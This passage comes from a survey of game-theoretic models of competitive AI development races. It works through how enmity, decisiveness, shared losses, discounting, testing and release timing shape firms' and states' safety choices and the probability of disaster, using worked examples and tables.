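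Restricting states to pausing or racing matters more. When two level states have W = 1 and m = 10, each does best to pause once C is above 1.6 if its rival pauses, but only once C is above 8.9 if its rival races. Between those values there are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, as in the coordination version of Abraham and colleagues' game. If the same states could choose any level of safety, there would be one equilibrium, and their safety would rise smoothly with C and become complete at C = 4. So whether trust matters in such a race depends partly on whether states can slow down by degrees.

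### If the loser can also cause a disaster

The original model counts only the winner's safety, as if the other teams stopped work once they lost. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists this among its own limitations, since a losing state may continue and build a dangerous system later. Risky tests during the race also make the losers' safety matter.

Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that only the winner's safety matters by letting the overall chance of avoiding disaster be a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. When no state knows any capability, including its own, and the highest score wins, with µ = 1 and e = 1, each state chooses a safety level of 0.5 if only the winner's safety counts. If the two count equally, each chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. This is because a state's caution still sets it back just as much in the race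 but now determines only half of the overall safety. When states know their own capabilities, the loser's safety also tends to be lower than the winner's, because the loser is usually the weaker state and weaker states take fewer precautions. The original assumption therefore makes the race look safer than it would be if several developers went on to build dangerous systems.

The model's assumption that complete safety is attainable is also optimistic. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a study that estimated about one accidental infection per 100 full-time person-years of work in high-containment biological laboratories.

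### How much speed does safety cost?

Every precaution in the model slows its developer down. Tan makes a similar assumption and calls the slowdown an "alignment tax". If complete safety lowers a developer's score by t points instead of one, the derivation for public capabilities gives the leader a safety of D/(t × e). With a lead (D) of 0.2 and the highest enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 when t is 1, 0.4 when t is 0.5, and complete when t is 0.2. Reducing t works in the same way as widening the range of capability, and if precautions didn't slow developers down, nobody would have a reason to skimp on them.

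Some safety methods seem to require little sacrifice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests adding synthetic text to a language model's training data and reports only a marginal effect on the model's general capabilities. The method needs no new algorithm and fits into existing training. Other precautions are inherently slow. A developer that releases a system in stages, or holds it back for months of testing, loses that time however efficient its methods are.

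Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, that use one company's language model in their products. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or faces penalties. Agencies can reduce such errors by collecting more training data, which in Tsoy's model does not make the chatbot less useful. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Competing agencies therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

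This is business stealing again, but here it rewards care. The reversal requires that safety not reduce performance and that the firm causing an accident pay for it. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Even within those limits, the company that supplies the language model may invest too little in safety because it doesn't collect the full value of the safety it provides. The trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore describes shared disasters and slow precautions better than it describes AI safety in general.

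### One choice, made once

Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team reduces its safety a little in response to the others, but their model calculates only where that process ends. Teams cannot delay their choice until they learn more, change course when a rival pulls ahead, or punish a rival for cutting corners. The model also holds decisiveness fixed, although in the race for the atomic bomb it seems to have risen as the work advanced.

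*Safety Not Guaranteed* models races between states that choose whether to deploy a risky technology before or after learning how to reduce its risks, rather than choosing how much safety to provide. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. It can therefore hold back at first and become dangerous later, which a model with a single choice cannot represent.

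When firms choose repeatedly, one can slow down on condition that its rival does the same, but only if it can see what the rival is doing. Gan reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a continuing race, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, or advancing capability no faster than safety. Secrecy could therefore weaken the restraint of two closely matched rivals in a longer race, even though it would make them more cautious in a single contest.

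## How the prize and the shared loss set the pace

*Racing to the Precipice* uses one number, enmity, to set both the prize and the stake, so neither can change without the other. Gan separates the two and adds a discount rate, so each quantity can be changed on its own to show how much it contributes to the speed of a race.

The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts a fixed share x of its computing power into capability research and another 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Halving the capability research share from 50% to 25% lengthens a company's takeoff only from 18 months to 22. The delay is small partly because the pace of progress depends on the square root of research computing power, and partly because computing power doubles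 every six months, so a slower company does more of its work when it has more computing power.

### The value of a month

A month's delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up, but the company also spends longer running systems that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V. It is the reduction in cumulative hazard from arriving one month later:

V(x) = H′(x) / τ(x)

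Here H(x) is the cumulative hazard over the takeoff period, H′(x) is the hazard that a little more research adds, and τ(x) is the time that the same extra research saves.

If V is 1%, one more month lowers the cumulative hazard H by 0.01. The probability of avoiding disaster is e^(−H), so the extra month raises that probability by about 1% of its current level. A company can therefore compare V directly with a percentage change in its winnings or a percentage lost to discounting.

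At a research share of 50%, the knowledge gained from one more month reduces the hazard by 10.8%, while the longer exposure adds 2.6%. The net reduction, V, is 8.3% (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding). V is much lower at slow speeds because there is less hazard to remove. At a research share of 0.06%, the cumulative hazard is only about 0.06, and a month of safety learning can reduce it by at most 0.005.

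Delay has value only because safety knowledge grows with time. Without that growth, waiting would just prolong the exposure, V would be negative at every speed in Gan's calibration, and no company or industry body would want to slow down.

### Three stopping conditions

There are N companies, and company n arrives at time T(x_n). If every company avoids disaster, company n keeps a stake B and also wins a prize Π with probability p_n. Its payoff is

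U_n = e^(−H_ind) × e^(−rT(x_n)) × (B + Πp_n)

The first factor is the probability that no company causes a disaster, where H_ind is the average of all the companies' H(x). Each company's research therefore contributes one Nth of the total hazard. The second factor discounts the winnings at a rate r until the company arrives, and the third is the expected winnings. The chance of winning depends on arrival dates:

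p_n = e^(−κT(x_n)) / (sum of e^(−κT(x_m)) over all companies m)

Here κ (kappa) is decisiveness, measured per month.

Suppose all the companies are moving at the same speed and one considers arriving a month later. Because its payoff is a product, the percentage changes simply add up:

- The industry's hazard falls by V/N, which raises the company's payoff by that percentage.
- Discounting costs it r.
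- Its chance of winning falls by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). As a percentage of its expected winnings, this costs κπ(N − 1)/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total winnings.

The company accepts the delay if the gain covers both costs. Multiplying through by N gives the condition in the race:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If the prize doesn't depend on speed, κ is zero and the condition is V ≥ Nr. If a common rule delays every company by a month, the industry's hazard falls by the whole of V and no company's odds change, so the condition is V ≥ r. The common rule maximises the companies' joint profit, subject to all of them using the same research share.

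Gan uses three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a prize worth three times the stake, which makes π one half. If one company waits a month while its rivals don't, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. It loses 2.5% of its expected winnings as a result, and another 0.25% to discounting. The reduction in hazard has to make up for this 2.75% loss, but the company's delay lowers the industry's hazard by only a third of V. The company therefore waits only if V is at least 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

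Of this 8.25%, discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, which would also count under a common rule. The hazard externality adds 0.50 points, because a company ignores the protection its delay gives two rivals. The remaining 7.5 points are business stealing, which comes from the contest.

| | Lowest V at which a month's delay is worthwhile | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
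|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Capability research continues even at a research share of 0.06%, because computing power keeps doubling whatever the companies do. After 69 months each company has about 2,900 times its original stock, and 0.06% of that is more than everything it had at the start. The low risk under the common rule therefore depends on the assumption that companies keep buying hardware at this rate for almost six years while using only 0.06% of it for capability research. Gan's payoffs include neither the cost of that hardware nor any revenue from customers during that time.

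### Prize, stake and decisiveness

The prize matters only relative to the stake. If both double, π and the speed of the race stay the same. A more valuable industry is therefore not necessarily more reckless, because the extra value may not go only to the winner.

The race condition depends on decisiveness and the prize's share only through their product, so lowering either has the same effect. The table below combines Gan's results for different levels of decisiveness and prize shares, and shows them as changes in the stake.

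| Change | Lowest V at which a month's delay is worthwhile | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Halve decisiveness | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Triple the stake | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Double decisiveness | 15.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Cut the stake to a third | 12.0% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

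If decisiveness is halved, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 1.6 instead of 2.5. Decisiveness might be lower if customers could easily switch to a better model released later. The companies still race, but they take 11 months longer. The outcome is close to that of the best common rule that delays arrival by no more than a year. Under that rule, the companies take 30 months and the risk is 47%.

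Doubling decisiveness has a smaller effect because the companies reach the limit of their computing power. With 5% reserved for safety, they can put at most 95% into research, and raising that share from 50% to 95% saves them only about three months.

A large enough stake stopped the race entirely in the careful-or-hurried example, but here a larger stake can remove only the contest. As B grows, π approaches zero and the condition approaches V ≥ Nr, which still leaves the hazard externality.

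A model with a different structure leads to similar conclusions about the prize and the stake. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance at a fixed speed and choose when to stop for good. Only development is dangerous, and a firm keeps earning profits from its existing technology after it stops. Each firm compares the percentage increase in profit from further progress with the hazard of making that progress, so multiplying all profits by ten would not change when the firms stop.

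In one of their examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate β with its own technology and also depends on its market share, with γ measuring how steeply that share responds to a lead. When two firms have equal technology, a small advance by one raises its profit at a proportional rate of β + γ/2. In any equilibrium, technology stops at or before the point where the hazard reaches that rate. If β is 0.3 and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4 per unit of technology, the limit is 1.0 units when γ is 0, 3.5 when γ is 1, and 4.7 when γ is 2.

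Another example has no prize. The firms sell the same product, and better technology lowers their production costs. With one set of numbers, enlarging the market from 5 to 8 lowers the limit from 0.59 to 0.12, and in a market of 9 or more the firms stop immediately. Firms in a large market already earn good margins, so a further cost reduction adds proportionally less, while a disaster would destroy everything they have, including their existing profit.

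If each firm also lost a fixed amount in a disaster, beyond its profits, such as the value its owners put on their own lives, that amount would effectively add to the stake. Larger profits would make this fixed loss relatively less important, so scaling up every profit would speed up the race after all.

### Discounting

Impatience matters in Gan's model because companies collect nothing until they arrive, and it affects a common rule more than a race. If the discount rate tripled to 0.75% a month, or about 9% a year, companies under the common rule would stop at the same point as companies without a contest do in the baseline. The takeoff period would shrink from 69 months to 55, and the risk would double to 12%. In the race, the required V would rise only from 8.25% to 9.75%.

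The stopping rule in *Racing to Ruin* does not depend on the discount rate. Progress raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage and a disaster destroys all of them, so discounting shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours pacing over racing, because the hazard can keep rising as racing firms move further past the safety threshold, and a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. The effect of patience depends on when the profits and the danger arrive, and none of the three models implies that impatience makes firms safer.

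### Who bears the loss

If a disaster in Gan's model ruined only the company that caused it, instead of all of them, and didn't improve the rivals' chances of winning the prize, the companies would race exactly as fast as before, because each was already counting only the loss of its own payoff. But slowing one company would no longer protect the others. The best common rule would then require V to be at least Nr, the same condition as for separate companies without a contest, and business stealing would be the only remaining cause of excess speed.

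Companies slow down if each has to count its rivals' losses as well as its own. Gan works out this case with the companies still competing. A company then accepts a month's delay when V is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.75%. All three companies cut their research to 3.1%, and the probability of disaster is 33%.

Two experimental studies, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, share a rule that makes the loss entirely private. In each round a player advances one step by choosing the safe option or one and a half by choosing the unsafe one. The player in front at the end wins 100, but their unsafe choices may cause a setback that wipes out the prize and everything else they have earned. A player who finishes behind keeps their earnings however many risks they took. No player can ruin another, so a hazard externality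 can't explain why people choose the unsafe option in this game.

Tan argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy a technology first, which appears to contradict the models in which a larger loss makes firms more careful. In a simplified example, two firms have a technology ready. Deployment has an 80% chance of success, which gives 100 to the firm that went first and nothing to the other, and a 20% chance of failure, which costs both firms D. A firm therefore expects 80 − 0.2D if it goes first and −0.2D if the other does, so going first is better by 80 whatever the value of D. When D is above 400, even the firm that goes first expects a loss, but it still prefers that to letting the other go first.

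If the loss is instead private, so that only the firm that deploys bears the loss from a failure, firm 1 compares an expected payoff of 80 − 0.2D from deploying with zero from holding back. It holds back when D is above 400.

The shared loss cancels out because firm 1 assumes that firm 2 will deploy anyway and create the same risk, so the size of the disaster gives firm 1 no reason to hold back alone. If firm 2 were willing to wait too, firm 1 would compare 80 − 0.2D with the payoff from both waiting, and D would matter again. D also matters in Gan's model, where a company that slows down removes part of the hazard even if its rivals carry on. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a high enough cost of losing control leads both states to pause. The models differ in how much danger remains when one firm holds back alone.

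### Why the contest explains 91% or 39%

In Gan's calibration, a common rule lowers the probability of disaster from 75% to 6% by removing both the contest and the hazard externality. The share of the reduction due to each depends on which is removed first.

| | Speed wins the prize | Speed doesn't affect the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each company counts only its own loss | V ≥ 8.25%, risk 75% | V ≥ 0.75%, risk 12% |
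| Each company counts every company's loss | V ≥ 2.75%, risk 33% | V ≥ 0.25%, risk 6% |

The risk is 75% at the top left, where both the contest and the hazard externality are present. Removing both lowers it to 6%, a drop of 69 points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, so the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, so the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

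The two forces multiply each other. When a company ignores its two rivals' losses, a month must be worth three times as much before the company will wait, whether or not there is a contest. This tripling adds only six points of risk without a contest, where the required value rises from 0.25% to 0.75%, but 42 points with one, where it rises from 2.75% to 8.25%. Neither force alone would produce anything close to the full race, so the 91% figure on its own overstates the contest's effect.

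### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. To illustrate how a government might cap risk, the group imagines assessors who estimate that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a system of risk limits could reduce this chance to about 40%. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

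Gan uses the 40% figure to work out how quickly safety knowledge grows, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would achieve the same reduction. The paper also assumes that racing companies put 50% of their computing power into research, and chooses κ to make this the equilibrium. At that speed, V is 8.25%. Discounting and the hazard externality contribute 0.75%, so the contest has to contribute the remaining 7.5%. With three companies and a prize share of one half, this requires a κ of 0.075.

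The speed and risk of the race are therefore inputs, and the model's results are what happens when the contest, the externality or both are removed. The calculation fixes only the product of κ and the prize's share of total winnings, so κ is not an estimate of what a head start is worth in the AI market. If the prize made up a quarter of total winnings instead of half, the same race would require a κ of 0.15, and a one-year lead would multiply a company's odds by 6.

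The result also depends on the assumed level of danger. Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25%, a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. V at the racing speed is then only 1.7%. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if removed first, 20% if removed second and 44% on average. The formula then requires a κ of only about 0.01, at which a one-year lead would improve a company's odds by about 12%. The same research spending can therefore reflect either a fierce contest over a very dangerous technology or a weak contest over a less dangerous one.

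Gan also fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety. In the model, companies use 45% of their computing power during the race to serve customers, which earns them nothing. If they were free to choose, they would move that share into safety research and arrive no later. The model can therefore show how rivalry affects speed, but not whether it also leads companies to put less into safety.

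### Where the fit fails

No value of κ makes 50% research an equilibrium if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in less time, so each extra month of exposure does more harm. When the takeoff period is nine months, exposure offsets 6.4 percentage points of the benefit of a month's delay, compared with 2.6 when it is 18 months. With a nine-month takeoff, V peaks at a research share of 16% and falls at higher shares. At 50%, a company could do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by racing at full speed, so the usual stopping condition identifies the worst choice instead of the best.

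Companies still have a reason to race when takeoffs are short. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, companies facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put the maximum 95% into research. Removing the contest first still accounts for 91% to 92% of the reduction in risk.

The fit also fails if safety knowledge grows so slowly that the 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from running existing systems rather than training new ones. In both cases, delay removes too little danger for 50% research to be a stable choice.

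At the other extreme, the technology may not be dangerous enough for the fit to work. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, V at 50% research is less than the 0.75% that discounting and the hazard externality contribute without any contest. At a risk of 10%, for example, V is 0.63%. Below the 11.8% threshold, the companies would put more than half their computing power into research even if speed didn't improve their chances of winning. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, which is below that threshold. But those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and Gan expects the risk to be higher if one occurs.

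## Deciding when to release a technology that may be unsafe

A firm that has finished a product but does not fully understand it can release it now or study it first. If it waits, it may learn whether the product is safe by running tests or watching what happens to a rival that releases first. The pre-emption games in the patent literature did not include this kind of learning because the technology in them was harmless.

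### Testing in private or on the market

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study this choice over two periods. Suppose a safe technology earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. With probability λ (lambda) the technology is unsafe, in which case it causes a disaster in the first period it is on sale and costs the firm L in liability. The firm then withdraws it, and no further harm follows. A firm that delays release in the first period can run a private trial, or beta test. A safe technology always passes, and the test catches an unsafe one with probability β (beta).

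Suppose a single firm faces λ = 55% and L = 100 and counts both periods equally. If it releases at once, its expected first-period payoff is 45 − 55 = −10. It then knows whether the technology is safe and earns 100 in the second period if it is, so its expected total is −10 + 45 = 35. If it tests first, its expected total is 45 − 55 × (1 − β), which is 45 with a perfect test and 28.5 with a test that catches 70% of unsafe technologies. Releasing at once is better for the firm whenever the test catches less than about 82% of unsafe technologies.

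Even a firm with no rival may release a product early at an immediate loss, because the market is a better test than the firm's own laboratory. This reason applies only if the firm can withdraw the product. If the harm continued into the second period, the firm would gain nothing from finding out early.

### Why a rival makes firms release sooner

A perfect test removes the reason to experiment on the market, leaving only the effect of rivalry. When both firms sell their technologies at the same time, they split the market, and each bears half the usual liability if its own technology is unsafe. If only one releases in the first period and its technology is safe, it keeps a share k of the market after the other enters. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to user data that improves the leader's product, switching costs, and AI systems that help build their successors. They also cite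 arguments that the data advantage may be weak where learning soon levels off.

With k = 90%, a firm whose rival waits compares two amounts:

- Releasing now costs it 10 in expected first-period losses.
- If both technologies are safe, it has 90% of the second-period market instead of 50%. This is worth 40 times the probability that both are safe.

When the two technologies have the same flaws, both are safe 45% of the time. The advantage is then worth 18, and the firm releases. If the rival also releases, the firm's share of the immediate loss is only 5, and it still gains 18 by releasing, because a firm that waited would have 10% of the market instead of 50%. The table shows the total expected payoffs with fully correlated and with independent risks, calculated from the paper's formulas.

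| First-period choices | Both technologies share the same risk | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 22.5 each | 34.9 each |
| One releases | 30.5 for the first, 4.5 for the other | 33.0 for the first, 26.8 for the other |
| Both release | 17.5 each | 29.9 each |

In both columns, the firms together lose 10 if both release early. With shared risks, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. With independent risks, both technologies are safe only 20% of the time, so the advantage of being first is worth 8.1. This is less than the 10 a firm loses by releasing alone but more than the 5 it loses by releasing alongside its rival. Each firm therefore waits if it expects the other to wait and releases if it expects the other to release. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. With these numbers, it can occur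 when the correlation is below about 0.19. Above that, releasing early is always better.

Correlation between the firms' risks matters because a head start is valuable only against a rival that also has a safe product. If the rival's technology fails, a firm with a safe one gets the whole second-period market whether or not it was first. Choi and colleagues think AI risks are likely to be correlated because most developers build on similar methods and a few underlying models.

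In this model, an unsafe product harms its maker and the public but not the rival firm, so the premature releases in the table come entirely from business stealing. With shared risks, a firm that releases alone gains 8 and its rival loses 18.

### Letting the rival take the risk

When risks are correlated, a firm can also learn from its rival's experience, which can shift the timing in the opposite direction. Suppose that the technologies share the same risk, λ is now 60%, the test catches 80% of unsafe technologies, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market.

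| First-period choices | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 9.2 each | 18.4 |
| One releases | 4 for the first, 16 for the other | 20 |
| Both release | 10 each | 20 |

The firms would earn the most in total if at least one of them released, but each does better by waiting, whatever the other does. A firm that releases alone expects to lose 20 in the first period and earn 24 in the second. Its rival learns just as much, risks nothing and expects to earn 16. If neither releases in the first period, both must rely on a test that misses one unsafe technology in five.

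Information from a market trial is a public good here, and the firms undersupply it because each can free-ride on its rival's trial. A firm may also wait when its risks are unrelated to its rival's, hoping that the rival will fail and leave it with a monopoly. This is most likely when being first brings little advantage.

Choi and colleagues find that the kind of mistake firms make depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. If both periods count equally and liability equals one period's profit, a first-mover share of 90% gives these ranges:

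| Probability that the technology is unsafe | First-period outcome compared with the joint-profit benchmark |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Both release, which also maximises joint profit |
| 50% to 64% | Firms may release too early |
| 64% to 73% | Firms may free-ride and release too late |
| Above 73% | Neither releases, which also maximises joint profit |

The boundary at 64% is 2k/(1 + 2k), so it falls to 55% if the first mover keeps only 60% of the market (k = 0.6). The accuracy of the test and the correlation also affect whether a distortion occurs within a range. Higher correlation makes early release more likely in the second row and generally makes free-riding more likely in the third. The ranges assume that when there are two equilibria, firms settle on the better one. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can cause premature release in the third row as well.

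Free-riding may protect the public, even though firms that hold back in the hope of learning from each other lose money. Choi and colleagues show that if a disaster would do enough harm to society and the two periods count equally, the social optimum is for neither firm to release in the first period. The conclusion reverses if the second period counts for much more, for example twice as much when tests catch only half of unsafe technologies, because an early disaster followed by withdrawal is then the lesser harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to a disaster from which society can't recover.

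### When both firms bear the loss

Tan's finding that a shared loss drops out of the decision to deploy first comes from comparing a leader's payoff with a follower's. The technology is worth V and works safely with probability p, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The first firm to deploy pays a cost I. If the technology is safe, the follower gets a share s of its value and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each firm loses D. The payoffs are

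Leader: (1 − s)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: spV − (1 − p)D

Setting the two equal removes the expected loss (1 − p)D and gives the pre-emption threshold:

V = I / ((1 − 2s)p)

Above this value, each firm would rather lead than follow. Two other thresholds do depend on D. The leader expects to break even at V = (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − s)p). Tan's planner, who adds up the two firms' payoffs, would deploy only above V = (I + 2(1 − p)D) / p.

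Suppose p is 80%, I is 10 and the follower gets no share.

| Loss to each firm in a disaster (D) | Leading beats following above | Leader breaks even at | Planner deploys above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 212.5 |
| 800 | 12.5 | 212.5 | 412.5 |

At V = 100 and D = 400, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 80. Tan concludes that the firms race to deploy a technology that they expect to lose by deploying, and calls the range between the second and third columns the "suicide region". A worse disaster makes this region wider. (The paper's formal statement subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but its algebra supports the claim.)

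### What the cancellation leaves out

The size of the disaster matters again if the rival is willing to hold back. In the example, a firm facing such a rival would lose 10 by deploying and nothing by holding back, so it does better to hold back too. The same is true throughout the suicide region, because the leader expects a loss at every value in it. A larger D therefore widens the range in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium, which is the same range in which Tan predicts a race.

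Tan anticipates part of this objection. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a large enough loss can produce restraint, but the countries have not yet started racing. Tan assumes that the race has begun and that each side expects the other to press on. In Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff, a side that does not strike first survives, and D returns to the condition. Tan also accepts that a leader able to verify that its rival is far from deploying would again consider whether deployment is worthwhile.

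Tan's conclusion has a better defence. Both firms may hold back today, but deployment will eventually become profitable as the technology becomes safer and more valuable. Each firm will then want to deploy just before the other, and the fear of being second can lead them to deploy earlier and earlier, even as early as today, as it did for the firms adopting a harmless technology.

Adding one more date to the example shows how far this defence goes. Suppose the firms can deploy now or wait for a second date, when both will certainly try to deploy and a coin toss will decide who leads. By then p has risen from 80% to 95%. With V still at 100 and D at 400, the leader on the second date expects 65 and the follower −20, an average of 22.5. A coin toss also decides who leads if both deploy now. The payoffs to one firm are:

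| | Rival deploys now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −45 | −10 |
| Wait | −80 | 22.5 |

Each firm does best by matching its rival's choice to deploy or wait. A firm should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 52% likely to wait. If D is 2,000 instead of 400, this threshold falls to 11%, because the gain from waiting when the rival also waits is much larger. The gain from deploying when the rival deploys is still 35, since D cancels out of that comparison.

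The outcome depends on how much the firms learn between the two dates. If p rises only from 80% to 81%, a firm that is sure its rival will wait still prefers to deploy now unless D is above 3,450. If p rises to 95%, the firm waits when D is above 183. Tan's result is therefore a good approximation when firms can deploy immediately and learn almost nothing from a short delay, but a poor one when waiting greatly improves safety and each firm can trust the other to wait. Tan's formula for p includes learning, but the firms compare leading with following at a single date, so they never consider the benefit of waiting.

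This affects Tan's prediction that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race. If the disaster convinced both firms that D was 2,000 rather than 400, the pre-emption threshold would not change, but in the version with two dates, waiting would become much easier to sustain.

### When each firm trusts only itself

The cancellation also requires the disaster to be equally likely whoever leads. Tan drops this assumption for a firm that believes its own technology is safer than its rival's. The pre-emption threshold, with no share for the follower, becomes

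V = (I − D × (p_self − p_rival)) / p_self

Suppose a firm thinks its own technology has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 75%. At D = 100, its threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. At D = 200, it falls to zero, so the firm would rather deploy a worthless technology than let its rival go first. With these beliefs, a greater danger makes the firm deploy sooner. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each presented taking part in the race as a way to make its outcome safer.

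Both firms hurry for this reason only if each thinks its own technology is safer, and at least one of them must then be wrong. If they agreed on which was safer, the firm with the less safe technology would have a reason to hold back. If its technology had a 75% chance of being safe and its rival's had an 80% chance, its threshold at D = 200 would be 26.7, compared with 13.3 if the two were equally safe.

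### How much delay a rival can cost

Fear of being second can lead firms to shorten development considerably, even when the advantage of being first is modest. The preliminary paper *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose systems become better and safer the longer they work on them. In the numerical version of the model, quality after t years is 1 − e^(−γt), where γ (gamma) is the speed of improvement. Harm to the public is the square of the gap between quality and its maximum of 1.

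If γ is 1 and the discount rate is 10% a year, a firm with no rival releases after about 29 months, when quality is 91% of its maximum. If it instead has one rival, and the first to release gets 60% of the market and the second 40%, the first release comes after about nine months, when quality is 51% of its maximum. The harm is then almost 30 times as great as with no rival. Even the firm with no rival releases too early for the public, because firms in Qi's model bear none of the harm and wait only to improve the product.

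### The laggard's gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from 2022, examines what happens when one state understands a technology better than another. In its model, states can have three levels of knowledge, and in each period a state has a fixed chance of moving up one level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe and effective.

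As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity measures how bad it is to lose without a disaster. On a scale where a disaster costs both states 100, suppose that losing costs 60. A laggard is otherwise certain to lose, but it can try its best available version once, with a 40% chance of winning, an 11% chance of disaster, and a 49% chance of no effect. Its expected loss from trying is 11 + 0.49 × 60 = 40.4, which is less than 60, so it takes the gamble. If losing cost only 20, the expected loss from trying would be 20.8, and the laggard would hold back. It would also hold back if losing cost 60 but its chance of winning were only 5%, with the same chance of disaster.

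If the laggard catches up, it can build something just as effective with better knowledge of the risks, so the chance of disaster might be 1% instead of 11%. It also has an even chance of winning if both states wait for the safe version, which makes losing less of a threat. A tie can therefore be safer than a race between a leader and a capable laggard.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a race with a laggard is more dangerous than a tie only if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is reasonably effective. Otherwise, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and both states then deploy the weaker version. The tie is therefore more dangerous, unless enmity is so low that neither state deploys before the technology is safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a closer race between two teams with known capabilities is always more dangerous.

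A dangerous laggard can also make the leader less careful. Since a disaster harms both states, the leader may deploy a riskier version to win before the laggard causes one. The leader resembles the firm in Tan's model that trusts only itself, except that the leader really is safer than its rival. This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but the draft's main results still hold in that case.

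### Safer technology, riskier choices

In this model, making the most powerful version of a technology safer reduces the chance that each use causes a disaster, but it may also lead states that had been content with the weaker version to switch to the powerful one. The draft calls this switching risk compensation.

The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster when two states are level at the middle stage of knowledge. In the draft's numerical example, an attempt with the weaker version ends the race half the time, including a 5% chance of disaster, and an attempt with the powerful version ends it 95% of the time. Each state has a 25% chance per period of reaching the safe level. Enmity is again measured on a scale where a disaster is a loss of 100.

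| Chance of disaster each time a state tries the powerful version | Overall risk, enmity 30 | Overall risk, enmity 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 31.5% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

At an enmity of 30, both states use the weaker version as long as the powerful one carries a risk above about 21%. If a safety improvement cuts this risk from 30% to 20%, both switch to the powerful version, and the overall risk rises from 8.7% to 21%. Researchers would have to cut the powerful version's risk below about 8.3% to make the race safer than it was before the improvement.

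At an enmity of 60, the states already use the powerful version when its risk is 30%, so the same improvement lowers the overall risk from 31.5% to 21%. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones. The draft suggests that researchers might sometimes hold back partial results until they can make a powerful weapon much safer, or instead work on making a weaker alternative safer.

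These figures describe the least dangerous equilibrium, which is the one the draft studies when there are several. They are also based on a fixed pace of learning. A government that could speed up its research by spending more might reach the safe version sooner, and would have less reason to gamble in the meantime.

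## Slowing down while rivals watch

A firm that spends years developing a technology can slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Most models of dangerous technology described so far leave this out, because in them nobody can respond to a choice before it takes effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe speed without a government to enforce it.

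### A safety threshold that keeps rising

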